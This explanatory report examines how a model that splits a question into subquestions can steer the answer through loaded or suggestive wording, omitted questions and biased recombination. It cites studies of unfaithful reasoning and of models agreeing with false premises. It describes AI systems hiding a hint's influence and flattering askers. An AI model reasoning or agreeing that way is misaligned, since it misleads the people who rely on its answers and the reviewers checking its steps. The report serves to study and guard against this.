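# Leading subquestions: how a model that decomposes a question can steer the answer

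## How question decomposition works and where a preferred answer can enter

Question decomposition is a way of answering a hard question by splitting it into smaller ones, answering those, and combining the results. In AI research, a language model (a program that writes text in reply to a prompt) usually does the splitting and often the answering too. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example. To find out whether The Shins formed before Paramore, a model asks when each band formed, gets 1996 and 2004, and answers yes.

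Decomposition is attractive mainly because it makes answers easier to check. Someone who cannot tell whether a long answer is right can often tell whether one small step is. *Factored Cognition*, a project of the research organisation Ought, pursued this idea by breaking thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks for contributors to carry out without knowing the big picture. Ought explains in a later tutorial that this lets people supervise the steps of the reasoning directly, whereas the usual approach is to train a system end to end and supervise only its final results.

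If the model that writes the subquestions already favors an answer, it can choose a set that steers towards that answer, even if every step is correct when checked on its own. How this happens depends on who does each part of the procedure and what each participant can see.

### The pipeline

In question decomposition, a *decomposer* splits the question into subquestions, an *answerer* answers one subquestion, and a *recomposer* combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question. One model can fill all three roles in separate calls. A call is a single run of the model on a single input, which is called its *context*. In each call, the model can use only its context and what it learned in training.

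Radhakrishnan and colleagues, nearly all at the AI company Anthropic, describe a full version of the procedure and compare it with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. In one worked example, the goal is to find the maiden name of the wife of the basketball player who holds the NBA scoring record. The decomposer writes three subquestions: who holds the record, who is that player's wife, and what is her maiden name. Only the first can be answered immediately, because the others have gaps to be filled with earlier answers. The answerer supplies "LeBron James", the decomposer writes that name into the next subquestion, and the two alternate until the decomposer has no more subquestions.

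| Stage | What the model sees | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Decompose | The original question, any answer options, instructions and worked examples | A list of subquestions, some with gaps for later answers |
| Answer | One subquestion, with general instructions and examples | A subanswer, or "Unknown" |
| Revise | The decomposer's earlier context plus the new subanswers | An updated list, with subquestions copied, edited or removed |
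| Stop | The same context as for revising | A marker meaning that it has the information it needs |
| Recompose | The original question, any answer options, and every subquestion with its subanswer | The final answer |

The answerer works in an *isolated context*, meaning it receives one subquestion without the original question or the other subquestions. Decomposition with this separation is called *factored decomposition*. Without the separation, a model can still split a question, but it writes the subquestions and subanswers in one continuous text that also contains the original question.

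The prompt states that someone else will answer each subquestion without seeing the original problem, so a subquestion that mentions "the teacher" must also specify which teacher. The prompt also instructs the decomposer to avoid unnecessary splits and trivial subquestions. These instructions are sensible, but they can make leaving out a needed subquestion look like an effort to be concise.

The decomposer reads the full original question, including any opinion the user has added. It also sees the subanswers when it decides what to ask next and when to stop, so a decomposer that favors one answer could drop a line of inquiry after an unfavorable subanswer, or stop as soon as the subanswers support its view. The recomposer's prompt states that the subanswers are accurate and instructs it to defer to them on all matters, although nobody has checked them at that point.

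Commercial research assistants now use much the same loop. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes "deep research" agents, systems that search for sources and write long reports, as converging on a cycle of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesising. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), the prompt for one such agent includes an instruction to break the user's question into sub-questions and keep splitting them until each is simple enough. The system in *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) also has the same roles, with an orchestrator that decides when it has gathered enough, unless it hits a limit on computing resources, and a writer that combines the findings. The system tags every piece of evidence with its source, so a reader can trace each claim in the report, but the tags don't show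 what evidence the system never looked for.

These products also commonly use separate contexts, for reasons that have little to do with bias. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* recommends them to keep irrelevant material away from the main agent and to let subagents search different facets of a query in parallel. A lead agent still acts as the decomposer, since it analyses the query and assigns the facets.

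### Faithfulness

A list of subquestions and subanswers is useful to a checker only if it is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects how the system actually reached its answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may leave the judge worse off than any other combination of the two properties. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies and someone can always find a case where it departs from the real process.

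*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation *unsound* if it cites factors that had no effect on the answer, and *incomplete* if it leaves out factors that did. Incompleteness is the main concern for decomposition. Suppose a user's hint shapes the list of subquestions and the recomposer then relies on every subanswer. The stated reasoning is sound because each step contributed to the answer, but it is incomplete because it omits the hint. This system would still score well on a test that alters a subanswer and checks whether the final answer changes.

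Luo and colleagues also argue that answering subquestions in separate contexts does not fully prevent the model from steering the answer, because it still sees the full input when it chooses what to ask.

### The favoured answer and where it comes from

The *favoured answer* is the answer the decomposer leans towards before it has received any subanswer, whatever the reason and whether or not the model mentions it. The closest term in the literature is "pre-committed answer", which Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, use for an answer that a model has determined before it writes out any reasoning. They look for it in the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, at the last position before the reasoning begins. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, ask whether a model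 decides to call an external tool before or after it reasons. This is arguably closer to a decomposer's situation, because a decomposer chooses what to do next and answers later.

However, a model can favour an answer without being committed to it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) cautions that a researcher may be able to decode an answer from a model's activations before the model would give it, and that the model might abandon that answer after further computation. For this report, a lean towards an answer is enough. The lean may be weak, and good evidence may overturn it if the decomposer asks for that evidence.

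The most obvious source of a preferred answer is a hint from the user. In one set-up from Radhakrishnan and colleagues, the user says "I think" a particular answer is correct, then asks for the model's own view. Other cues in the prompt can have a similar effect, even when no one states an opinion. In another of their set-ups, the correct option in every worked example is "A", which can lead the model to pick "A" again.

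Sometimes a model already leans towards an answer before it starts reasoning. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, estimate these prior beliefs by having a model choose an answer without reasoning and measuring the probability it gives each option. The more concentrated the probability is on one option, the stronger the belief. A model may even lean towards an answer because of the question's form rather than its subject. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, gave models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", asking each question separately and without hints. A model that repeatedly answers "yes" to both, with a plausible argument each time, probably has a lean towards "yes" that it doesn't disclose in its arguments.

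A preferred answer can also enter through pressure to reach an outcome. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) uses prompts that instruct a model to interpret a set of statistical results. One prompt tells the model to develop the strongest evidence-based case that the findings matter, and another tells it to look only for weaknesses. Neither calls for a false statement, and the pressure comes entirely from what the model is told to look for. A decomposer's instructions could easily contain something similar, such as "find out how the supplier caused this".

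A decomposer can steer the answer without any intent to mislead, just as an honest engineer with a hunch will tend to investigate the hunch. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents a short paragraph stating a belief about a disputed scientific question and told all of them to analyse the same data rigorously. They told no agent to reach a particular result, yet the beliefs shifted both which analyses the agents explored and which they chose to report. The agents were choosing statistical models rather than subquestions, so the study is only indirect evidence about decomposition. It does suggest that a reviewer should judge the list of subquestions rather than the model's motive, since the reviewer can check whether the list favours one conclusion but mostly can't determine why the model wrote it.

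### An outage on Tuesday

Suppose a company installs a software update on some of its servers on Monday, and on Tuesday its service goes down. A manager asks a model, "Did Monday's software update cause Tuesday's outage?" and adds, "I think it was the update." A fair decomposer might write:

- When did the update reach the servers, and when did the outage begin?
- What else changed between those two times?
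- Did servers without the update also fail?

The timing question can rule out the update if the trouble started before the installation. If the trouble started afterwards, that is only weak evidence that the update caused it, because something else that Monday could have been the cause. Asking what else changed raises other possible causes, such as a surge in traffic or an expired security certificate. The question about the other servers is probably the most informative. The update is a more likely cause if they stayed up and a much less likely one if they also went down, though an engineer would still want to check whether a fault on one server had spread to the others.

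Suppose the decomposer favours the update as the cause, perhaps because of the manager's remark. It might ask, "Which part of the update triggered the outage?" This is a *loaded* subquestion. It takes for granted the disputed claim that the update caused the outage (its *presupposition*), and any direct answer accepts that claim. An answerer in an isolated context hasn't seen the original question, so it can't know that the cause is in dispute. If it replies "the new database settings", the recomposer receives what looks like a finding that the update was at fault.

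The subquestion might instead be "Wasn't the update the cause?" This is *suggestive*, because the phrasing signals which answer the questioner expects. It isn't loaded, because the answerer is free to say no. Loaded and suggestive subquestions are both *leading*, and a careful reader has some chance of spotting either from the wording alone.

In the last version, the decomposer keeps the fair list's questions about timing and other changes unchanged, but replaces the remaining one with "Did servers with the update fail?" The answerer truthfully says yes. Every subquestion is neutral and every subanswer is true, but we would expect that "yes" whether the update was at fault or something else had taken down every server in the building. The list is a *biased subquestion set* because it never asks about the servers without the update, and nobody can find that omission by inspecting the subquestions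 one at a time.

### Three points of entry

Wan and colleagues have a compact way of showing where a prior belief can act on step-by-step reasoning. Write *Q* for the question, *B* for the belief, *R* for the reasoning and *A* for the answer. Then

*P*(*A*, *R* | *Q*, *B*) = *P*(*R* | *Q*, *B*) × *P*(*A* | *Q*, *R*, *B*)

The belief appears in both factors on the right. It can influence which reasoning the model writes, and it can influence which answer the model draws from that reasoning. In factored decomposition *R* has two parts, the subquestions *S* and the subanswers *T*. For a single round with isolated contexts, and a belief that comes only from a hint attached to the question, the formula becomes

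*P*(*A*, *S*, *T* | *Q*, *B*) = *P*(*S* | *Q*, *B*) × *P*(*T* | *S*) × *P*(*A* | *Q*, *S*, *T*, *B*)

The middle factor contains neither the question nor the hint, which is the purpose of isolating the answerer. It does contain the subquestions, and the hint may have shaped those. (A belief from training is a different matter, since the same model carries it into every call.)

A favoured answer can enter through the *wording* of a subquestion, as when the decomposer asks which part of the update triggered the outage. It can also enter through *selection*, meaning what the decomposer asks, what it leaves out and when it stops. Finally, it can enter at *recomposition*. Radhakrishnan and colleagues note that the model may still ignore subanswers that do not fit its biases, so even if a fair list of subquestions shows that servers without the update failed too, the recomposer could still blame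 the update. Their instruction to defer to the subanswers discourages this, but it also makes the recomposer more dependent on the decomposer's choice of subquestions.

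## Loaded and suggestive wording in a single subquestion

One badly worded subquestion can be enough to steer an answerer. "Which part of the update triggered the outage?" and "Wasn't the update the cause?" both push towards blaming the update. The answerer can resist the second question by answering no, but to resist the first it has to identify the unstated assumption that the update caused the outage, and dispute that instead of answering the question.

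### What a question takes for granted

Linguists usually define presupposition for statements first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) gives a definition that goes back to the philosopher Peter Strawson, in which one sentence presupposes another if the second must be true for the first to be true or false. "The King of France is bald" presupposes that France has a king, so on Strawson's view the sentence is neither true nor false if there is no king.

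The definition also applies to questions. A yes-or-no question has two direct answers, a statement and its denial. If both require some claim to be true, nobody can answer the question directly without accepting that claim.

Linguists test for a presupposition mainly by checking whether a claim survives when the sentence containing it is denied or turned into a question. They call this survival *projection*. Someone who says "The engineers know that the update caused the outage" takes for granted that the update was the cause. So does someone who says "The engineers don't know that the update caused the outage" or asks "Do the engineers know that the update caused the outage?" The sentence "The update caused the outage" also commits the speaker to the update being the cause, but that commitment disappears in "The update didn't cause the outage" and "Did the update cause the outage?"

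The same idea works for questions that begin with "which", "why" or "when", even though they have no yes or no answers to compare. Each direct answer to "Which part of the update triggered the outage?" names a part, such as the database settings or the login code, and so implies that some part of the update triggered the outage.

Many ordinary words and constructions carry presuppositions. Linguists call them *triggers*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten groups of them as only a small sample. Several would fit easily into a list of subquestions about the outage:

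| Subquestion | Trigger | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Do the engineers know that the update caused the outage? | "know" | The update caused the outage |
| Has the update stopped crashing servers? | "stopped" | The update used to crash servers |
| Who was on duty before the update broke the service? | a clause with "before" | The update broke the service |
| Where was the fault in the update? | "the fault" | The update had a fault |
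| Was it the update that caused the outage? | "it was … that" | Something caused the outage |

The last of these is fairly harmless, since everyone involved already accepts that something caused the outage. The others all imply a claim that counts against the update.

Presuppositions don't always project. An answerer can cancel one by denying it outright: "No, they don't know that, because the update didn't cause it." Stress can also affect whether a presupposition projects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a warning to a student about what will happen if a teaching assistant "discovers that your work is plagiarized". A speaker who stresses "discovers" seems to know about the plagiarism already, while one who stresses "plagiarized" may not know whether there was any. Written subquestions don't mark stress, so "Did the engineers discover that the update caused the outage?"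 can be read either way. A reviewer might take it as an open question about what the engineers found, while the answerer takes the cause as settled.

### Loaded, suggestive and double-barrelled questions

Answering "no" to a suggestive subquestion rejects the disputed claim, but the same answer to a loaded one leaves the claim unchallenged. A subquestion can be both loaded and suggestive. "Wasn't the update the cause?" suggests that the update was responsible, and the words "the cause" presuppose that the outage had a single cause. If the outage came from a new setting combined with an unusual surge in traffic, neither "yes" nor "no" is quite right. The suggestion can also come from a sentence before the question, as in "Several engineers suspect the update. Did it cause the outage?", where the question itself is neutral.

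A *double-barrelled* question contains two questions but allows only one answer, such as "Did the update change the database settings and bring the service down?" Suppose the answerer has confirmed that the settings changed but has found nothing about why the service failed. It can't say "yes" without affirming both halves, or "no" without leaving unclear which half is wrong. Some double-barrelled questions are only confusing, but one that joins an easy claim to a disputed one can steer the answerer toward the answer the decomposer favours, because evidence for the easy claim can seem to support the disputed one.

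Logic textbooks often treat these faults as one. Lander University's *Complex Question* lists "loaded question", "double question" and "many questions" as names for the same fallacy. Courts tend to distinguish them. In *Glass v. State*, a lawyer suggested to a witness that some trouble had started over issues involving the witness, his wife and the Glass family, and ended with "wasn't it?" The appeal court agreed that the question was improper. It assumed facts that weren't in evidence, was vague, and was a double question. The ending also made it suggestive.

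The distinction matters because each kind of question needs a different fix. Rephrasing can fix a suggestive question, and splitting can fix a double-barrelled one. A loaded question usually needs a preceding question about whether its premise is true.

### When is a presupposition disputed?

Every question presupposes something. "When did the outage begin?" presupposes that there was an outage, so a ban on presuppositions would rule out good subquestions. A presupposition is a problem only when it is in dispute, and a reviewer can't tell that from the subquestion alone.

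A reasonable first check is to compare the presupposition with each answer that the original question allows. The manager asked whether Monday's update caused Tuesday's outage, so the possible answers are yes and no. A presupposition that the outage happened fits both, and the manager's question already contains it. A presupposition that some part of the update triggered the outage fits only "yes", so that subquestion presupposes an answer to the manager's question.

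A less blatant premise appears in "Why did the team release the update without testing it?", which presupposes that the team skipped the tests. An untested update can still be harmless, so this premise doesn't rule out "no". But untested updates probably break things more often than tested ones, so accepting the premise makes "yes" more likely. It seems sensible to count a premise as disputed if nobody has established it and it is noticeably more probable under one answer than under another. Loading is then a matter of degree, and reviewers will sometimes disagree about how large the difference in probability must be.

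Lander University considers a complex question acceptable if both sides accept its premise. For example, a supervisor who knows that an employee has been putting off a job can fairly ask when the employee is going to stop stalling. Lander also stresses that a question isn't an argument, so no fallacy occurs until someone uses the hidden premise as evidence for a conclusion. That may never happen in ordinary conversation, but it nearly always happens in question decomposition, because the recomposer's job is to draw a conclusion from the subanswers.

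Decomposition also involves a third party, the person who later checks the steps. If the update did cause the outage, asking which part of it triggered the outage may well lead to the right final answer. But the checker will find no step that shows the update was at fault, and the procedure could have produced the same steps and conclusion if the update had been harmless.

Decomposition is supposed to let a subquestion take for granted what an earlier subanswer has established. Once the answerer has identified LeBron James as the record holder, for example, the decomposer can ask about his wife. Theories of presupposition allow for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "Fred left. Mary knows that Fred left" is a natural sequence, because the first sentence supplies what the second takes for granted, while the reverse order sounds odd.

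The earlier subanswer does have to imply the premise, though, and a small gap between them is easy to overlook when the next question seems to follow naturally. Suppose the answerer has confirmed that the servers with the update failed. The decomposer then asks, "Why did the update make those servers fail?" The subanswer established only that the servers failed, and the new question adds the claim that the update was the cause. An earlier subanswer may also be a reply to a leading question, in which case the later premise is no better supported than the premise of that question.

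An answerer in an isolated context lacks this history, so it can't tell a well-supported premise from an invented one. A decomposer can mark the premise as an assumption with an "if", as in "If the update caused the outage, which part is most likely to be responsible?" Because the "if" clause supplies the claim that the rest of the question relies on, the question as a whole no longer presupposes it. The recomposer then has to treat the reply as conditional.

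### Who can resist a leading question

Whether a court allows a leading question, roughly what this report calls a suggestive one, depends heavily on who is answering. In American federal courts, the U.S. Code's *Rule 611* (2010) generally bars lawyers from asking leading questions on direct examination, when they question a witness their own side has called. It ordinarily allows such questions on cross-examination, when a lawyer questions the other side's witness. The wording that took effect in December 2011, which Justia reproduces, keeps this distinction.

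*§ 20.03 Leading Questions*, a section of an evidence textbook, explains that the law assumes a witness under cross-examination is less susceptible to suggestion. A friendly witness may want to help and will give the answer the question suggests, while a witness for the other side has a reason to resist it.

Whether leading questions should be allowed depends more on the relationship between the lawyer and the witness than on the formal label for the questioning. In the textbook's example, the patient's lawyer in a malpractice case calls the doctor to testify. When the doctor's own lawyer then questions the doctor, it is technically cross-examination, but leading questions shouldn't be allowed because the two are on the same side.

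The official notes in the U.S. Code also recognise exceptions for child witnesses and adults with communication problems, even though these witnesses may be quite easy to lead. Presumably the court would otherwise struggle to get their testimony at all. Another exception covers undisputed preliminary matters, where a hint about the expected answer can do little harm. The rule is flexible, and the notes describe appeal courts as almost totally unwilling to overturn a decision because of a leading question.

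Courts can be stricter about loaded questions. In *Brown v. State*, an Alabama court described it as an error, even on cross-examination, to build a question on facts that nobody has testified to. A law-school exercise from Indiana University likewise treats "assumes facts not in evidence" as a separate objection from "leading". The stricter treatment makes sense if the concern is how easily a witness can resist the suggestion. A hostile witness can easily say no to "Wasn't it the update?", but no isn't a possible answer to "Which part of the update was it?", so the witness has to object to the question itself. Lander University notes that interrogations, exams and cross-examinations sometimes don't permit that.

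An answerer is more like a friendly witness than a hostile one. It is often the same model as the decomposer, its developers trained it to be helpful to whoever is asking, and there is no opposing lawyer to object. Its available replies may also be too narrow. In the pipeline that Radhakrishnan and colleagues built, the answerer can reply "Unknown". If the subquestion is "Which part of the update triggered the outage?", that reply doesn't challenge the premise that the update was responsible, and a recomposer could take it to mean that engineers haven't yet found the faulty part.

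Wu, Liu and Oktar (2025) discuss vigilance towards the motives behind what people say, and cite earlier research suggesting that language models may have difficulty with it. An answerer that sees only a single subquestion has very little information for judging the motive behind it, since it doesn't know what conclusion the subquestion is meant to support.

### One word in a question to eyewitnesses

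This kind of wording can influence people even when they have just seen the events in question. Loftus (1975) describes an experiment she ran with Guido Zanni, in which 100 students watched a short film of a multi-car accident and then filled in a 22-item questionnaire. Six of the items mattered to the experiment, three about things that had appeared in the film and three about things that hadn't. These six questions began "Did you see a …" for half the students, as in "Did you see a broken headlight?", and "Did you see the …" for the other half.

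The word "the" is a presupposition trigger. "Did you see the broken headlight?" presupposes that there was a broken headlight, so a student who answers "no" seems only to have missed it. When students were questioned about a film, those whose questions used "the" reported seeing things that weren't in it roughly twice as often as those whose questions used "a", and they answered "I don't know" less often.

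Most students in both groups still avoided the false report, so the word shifted the answers without determining them. The fall in "I don't know" replies may matter just as much for decomposition. Guesses need to be identifiable when subanswers are combined, and this wording made people less likely to say they were unsure.

### How language models respond

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, ran a much larger test on language models. They collected about 13,000 claims, most of them true or false statements from Wikipedia, with smaller sets about health and from scientific papers, and turned each claim into queries with five levels of presupposition. One false claim places the Great Sphinx of Giza east of the Nile. In the neutral query, the user asks the model to verify the claim. At the second level, the user mentions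 having heard it and asks for more information. At the third, the user calls it widely accepted and asks for further evidence. At the two strongest levels, the user asks the model to write an article or report confirming it.

The study focused mainly on reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they reply. Averaged over all five levels, these models failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims. They were only 2–11 percentage points more accurate overall than the same models with reasoning switched off or turned down.

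Those averages aren't ideal for judging subquestions, because a model that writes a one-sided article on request may be following instructions, and a decomposer would rarely ask for one. The first three levels are closer to what a decomposer would ask. The table gives the percentage of correct responses at those levels, with reasoning turned on. A correct response rejects a false claim or agrees with a true one.

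| Model | False claim, neutral | False claim, tentative belief | False claim, presented as accepted | True claim, neutral | True claim, presented as accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78.8 | 68.7 | 63.4 | 63.8 | 77.9 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 80.0 | 71.4 | 69.5 | 57.5 | 67.6 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 78.9 | 70.5 | 67.9 | 66.9 | 76.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 79.2 | 71.1 | 66.7 | 68.6 | 78.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.7 | 77.9 | 74.5 | 74.3 | 83.2 |
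| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0 | 79.2 | 76.4 | 80.3 | 86.1 |

Even with neutral wording, the models failed to reject 15–21% of the false claims, so a good part of the headline figure probably comes from not knowing the facts. The change across each row shows the effect of the wording. Moving from a neutral query to one that presents the claim as accepted lowered scores by 8–15 points on false claims and raised them by 6–14 points on true ones, so the models became more agreeable whether or not the claim was true.

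That makes agreement less informative. If we assume for simplicity that Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with every false claim it failed to reject, then under neutral wording it agreed with 80.3% of true claims and 16.0% of false ones, so agreement was about five times as likely for a true claim. When the query presented the claim as accepted, the figures were 86.1% and 23.6%, a ratio of about 3.6. A recomposer that receives only "yes" has no information about which wording produced it.

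At the third level, reasoning helped some models more than others. It raised GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy on false claims from 47.9% to 63.4% but barely changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's. It also led models to give fewer neutral responses. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 cases in which two of the models had supported a false claim. In 57% of them the model expressed uncertainty in its reasoning, and in 43% it picked out supporting facts, left out contrary ones or misrepresented the evidence. Half of these cases came from the two levels that request an article, so the 43% figure may be lower for prompts that resemble subquestions. The uncertainty is still a concern for any pipeline that passes on the subanswer without the reasoning, because the model's doubts would be lost.

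The rejection rate also depends heavily on the subject. Averaged over all five levels, Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning rejected 75.8% of the false claims from Wikipedia but only 48.6% of those from scientific papers. People are most likely to use decomposition on hard, specialised questions, where the answerer may be less likely to reject a false claim.

These results have three limitations when applied to loaded subquestions. First, at the second and third levels the user mostly states the claim openly before asking about it, so the queries resemble "Several engineers suspect the update" more than "Which part of the update triggered the outage?" A hidden premise might be harder to spot than an open one. Second, in one of the neutral level's templates, the user wants to learn more about "how" the claim is so, which takes the claim for granted and could make the measured effect too small. Third,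 the models all date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to lead.

### Loaded questions about facts the model knows

In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) used questions that fit the definition of loading much better. They took the positions of four German parties on 38 policy claims from an official voting-advice tool, reversed them, and put the false versions after verbs such as "discover" and "resent". One question was whether voters resented the AfD, a far-right party, for not favouring permanent border controls between EU states. The AfD does favour them, so answering either "yes" or "no" accepts a falsehood.

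They asked each of three models 882 loaded questions in German, three times per question. Seven annotators judged whether each reply accepted the false premise, rejected it or was too imprecise to classify. If the model said it didn't know enough to answer, the reply counted as a rejection.

| Model | Accepted the premise | Imprecise | Rejected the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.4% | 20.5% | 38.1% |
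| Llama-3-8B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 20.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.1% | 25.5% | 10.4% |

To check what the models already knew, Lachenmaier and colleagues also asked directly, for every fact, whether the party held the position and whether it didn't, three times each. A model that got all six replies right very probably knew the fact. Even when GPT-4o had done so, it rejected the false premise all three times for only 52.7% of the loaded questions.

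Knowledge still helped GPT-4o reject false premises. When it got at most one of the six direct replies right, it accepted the false premise all three times for 85.4% of the loaded questions. Llama-3-8B answered the direct questions correctly only 51.4% of the time, about what guessing would achieve, so it often had little knowledge with which to challenge a false premise.

These are 2024 models, and two of them are small, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems. Because "discover" has the two readings described earlier, a model's "no" might sometimes have been a denial of the claim. Lachenmaier and colleagues also didn't analyse replies to loaded questions with true premises, so it isn't clear how often a model that rejects false premises would also wrongly reject true ones.

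### Why an answerer goes along with the premise

Part of the explanation is *accommodation*, in which a listener adjusts their beliefs to fit what a speaker takes for granted. People do this all the time, usually with good reason. If a colleague mentions having to pick up her sister, people accept that she has a sister without asking her to confirm it.

An answerer in an isolated context has even more reason to accept the premise, because its only information about Tuesday's outage comes from the subquestion and any attached documents. If someone asks which part of the update was responsible, the natural inference is that they have already traced the outage to the update. A model can object to a false premise about the Sphinx or the AfD if it learned the truth in training, but it can't check a premise about a private incident unless it has server logs that settle the matter.

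Models also seem biased toward agreeing with the person asking. GPT-4o correctly answered 89.5% of the direct political questions whose correct answer was "yes", and 63.6% of those whose correct answer was "no". For Mistral-7B the figures were 80.1% and 43.1%. Lachenmaier and colleagues compare this to *face-saving*, the human habit of avoiding contradiction to protect another person's self-image. Sathyanathan and colleagues suspect that models treat agreement as what the user wants. This tendency would affect suggestive subquestions most directly, since an answerer can resist them just by answering "no".

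A model may also fail to notice the premise. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports a test with 500 ordinary questions and 500 that rest on a false presupposition, all written by users of a Reddit forum. The models answered both kinds equally fluently, so readers could not use fluency to spot a faulty question. Asking the models directly whether a question's premises were sound helped only a little. Qwen2.5-7B gave the sound questions an average score of 0.93 and the faulty ones 0.84. Agreeableness may again be part of the reason, because calling a question sound is also a way of agreeing with the person who asked it.

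The possible remedies depend on which of these is happening. An instruction to contradict the asker when necessary could help a model that knows the fact but withholds it, as GPT-4o sometimes seemed to do. It would help much less when the answerer can't know whether the update caused the outage. That answerer needs either evidence about the cause or a subquestion that doesn't assume the update was responsible.

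## How a choice of neutral questions can favour one conclusion

Even if a reviewer removes every leading subquestion and the answerer gets the rest right, the recomposer can still reach the wrong conclusion about what caused Tuesday's outage, because it receives only the answers to questions the decomposer chose.

### Bias by outcome and bias by process

A set of subquestions is *biased by outcome* if answering them truthfully leads to a different conclusion than truthful answers to all the relevant questions would support. It is *biased by process* if the decomposer would have written a different set had it favoured a different answer to the original question.

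The philosopher Thomas Kelly treats bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Bias* explains, and either a procedure or its result can depart from one. A biased procedure can still produce an unbiased result. Public Discourse (2023), reviewing the same book, gives the example of someone who relies on a single city to learn about the whole United States, when that city happens to be perfectly representative.

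In the outage example, the decomposer can likewise generate questions only about the cause the manager suspects, whether that is the update or the traffic, which is bias by process. But if the update was at fault, and a full investigation would confirm it, the questions about the update lead to the right conclusion and have no bias by outcome.

For the reverse case, suppose the decomposer always uses a checklist that the company wrote years ago. The questions on it are when the last change was made, whether the changed servers failed, and whether the error log mentions a changed component. The manager's opinion has no effect on the list, so there is no bias by process. But if every server in the building goes down for some other reason, the answers to these questions will still point to the update.

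*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of a list that produces the wrong verdict without favouring anyone. An AI judge graded reports on security weaknesses in made-up cloud systems by answering a list of yes-or-no checks, and a report passed only if every answer was yes. The researchers knew which reports were correct because they had planted the flaws. Six handwritten checks per system passed 95.8% of the correct reports, while twelve checks written by a model passed 4.2%. Using a different model as the judge changed these figures by only a few percentage points.

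Nearly all the model-written checks that failed a correct report asked for something the report didn't need to contain, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. "Does the report recommend disabling anonymous access?" is a neutral question, and "no" was a true answer. The model wrote the checks from a description of each system, without seeing the reports, so it can't have favoured a verdict on any of them. Asgari and colleagues also point out that this problem is hard to spot by looking at one check at a time. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of correct reports, and the errors are independent, only about 60% of correct reports pass all ten.

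Leaving checks out caused the opposite error. The judge caught 52.1% of the flawed reports with two of the handwritten checks, 74.0% with four, and 100% with all six.

Bias by outcome is what ultimately matters to the manager, but measuring it requires knowing what the full set of relevant questions would have shown. Bias by process is easier to test, because a tester can change the manager's hint, run the decomposer again and compare the lists. This takes many runs, since a model's output varies from one run to the next, and it is harder if the lean comes from training and the tester can't switch it off. A difference between the lists also doesn't show which conclusion the questions favour. A decomposer that tries hard to disprove whatever it favours would also meet this definition of bias, although most reviewers would welcome that behaviour.

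### What an omitted answer is worth

The effect of an omission is easiest to see in odds. Even odds, or 1 to 1, mean a probability of 50%, and odds of 8 to 1 mean 8/9, or 89%. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a new answer:

new odds = old odds × *P*(answer | the update was the cause) / *P*(answer | something else was the cause)

The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*. An answer that is twice as likely if the update was the cause as if it was not doubles the odds that it was. The table starts from even odds, uses invented probabilities, and assumes that the answers are independent for a given cause.

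| True answer | Probability if the update was the cause | Probability if something else was | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outage began after the update reached the servers | 100% | 50% | 2 to 1 (67%) |
| The error log mentions a component that the update changed | 60% | 30% | 4 to 1 (80%) |
| An earlier update also caused an outage | 40% | 20% | 8 to 1 (89%) |
| Servers without the update failed too | 5% | 80% | 1 to 2 (33%) |

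If the decomposer asks only the first three questions, the recomposer ends up 89% confident that the update was at fault. All three answers are true, and each is real evidence. The answer to the fourth question divides the odds by 16, which outweighs the other three answers together and makes the update the less likely explanation.

The recomposer makes no arithmetic mistake with this list. A list that relies on "Did servers with the update fail?" would mislead only a recomposer that wrongly treats the answer as evidence. A "yes" is about equally likely whatever the cause, so its likelihood ratio is about 1 and it should leave the odds almost unchanged. Repetition can mislead in a similar way. If the decomposer asks about the timing in three different forms, the true odds after all three answers are still 2 to 1, but a recomposer that counts them as separate evidence gets 8 to 1.

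A list of subquestions can have a gap in it without being misleading. Given only the first three answers, 89% is the right level of confidence. On the table's figures, an answerer would then have a 13% chance of finding that the other servers failed too, which would lower the probability to 33%. Otherwise it would rise to 97%. Weighted by their chances, these average to 89%, so leaving the question out makes the recomposer less accurate but doesn't push it towards the update on average.

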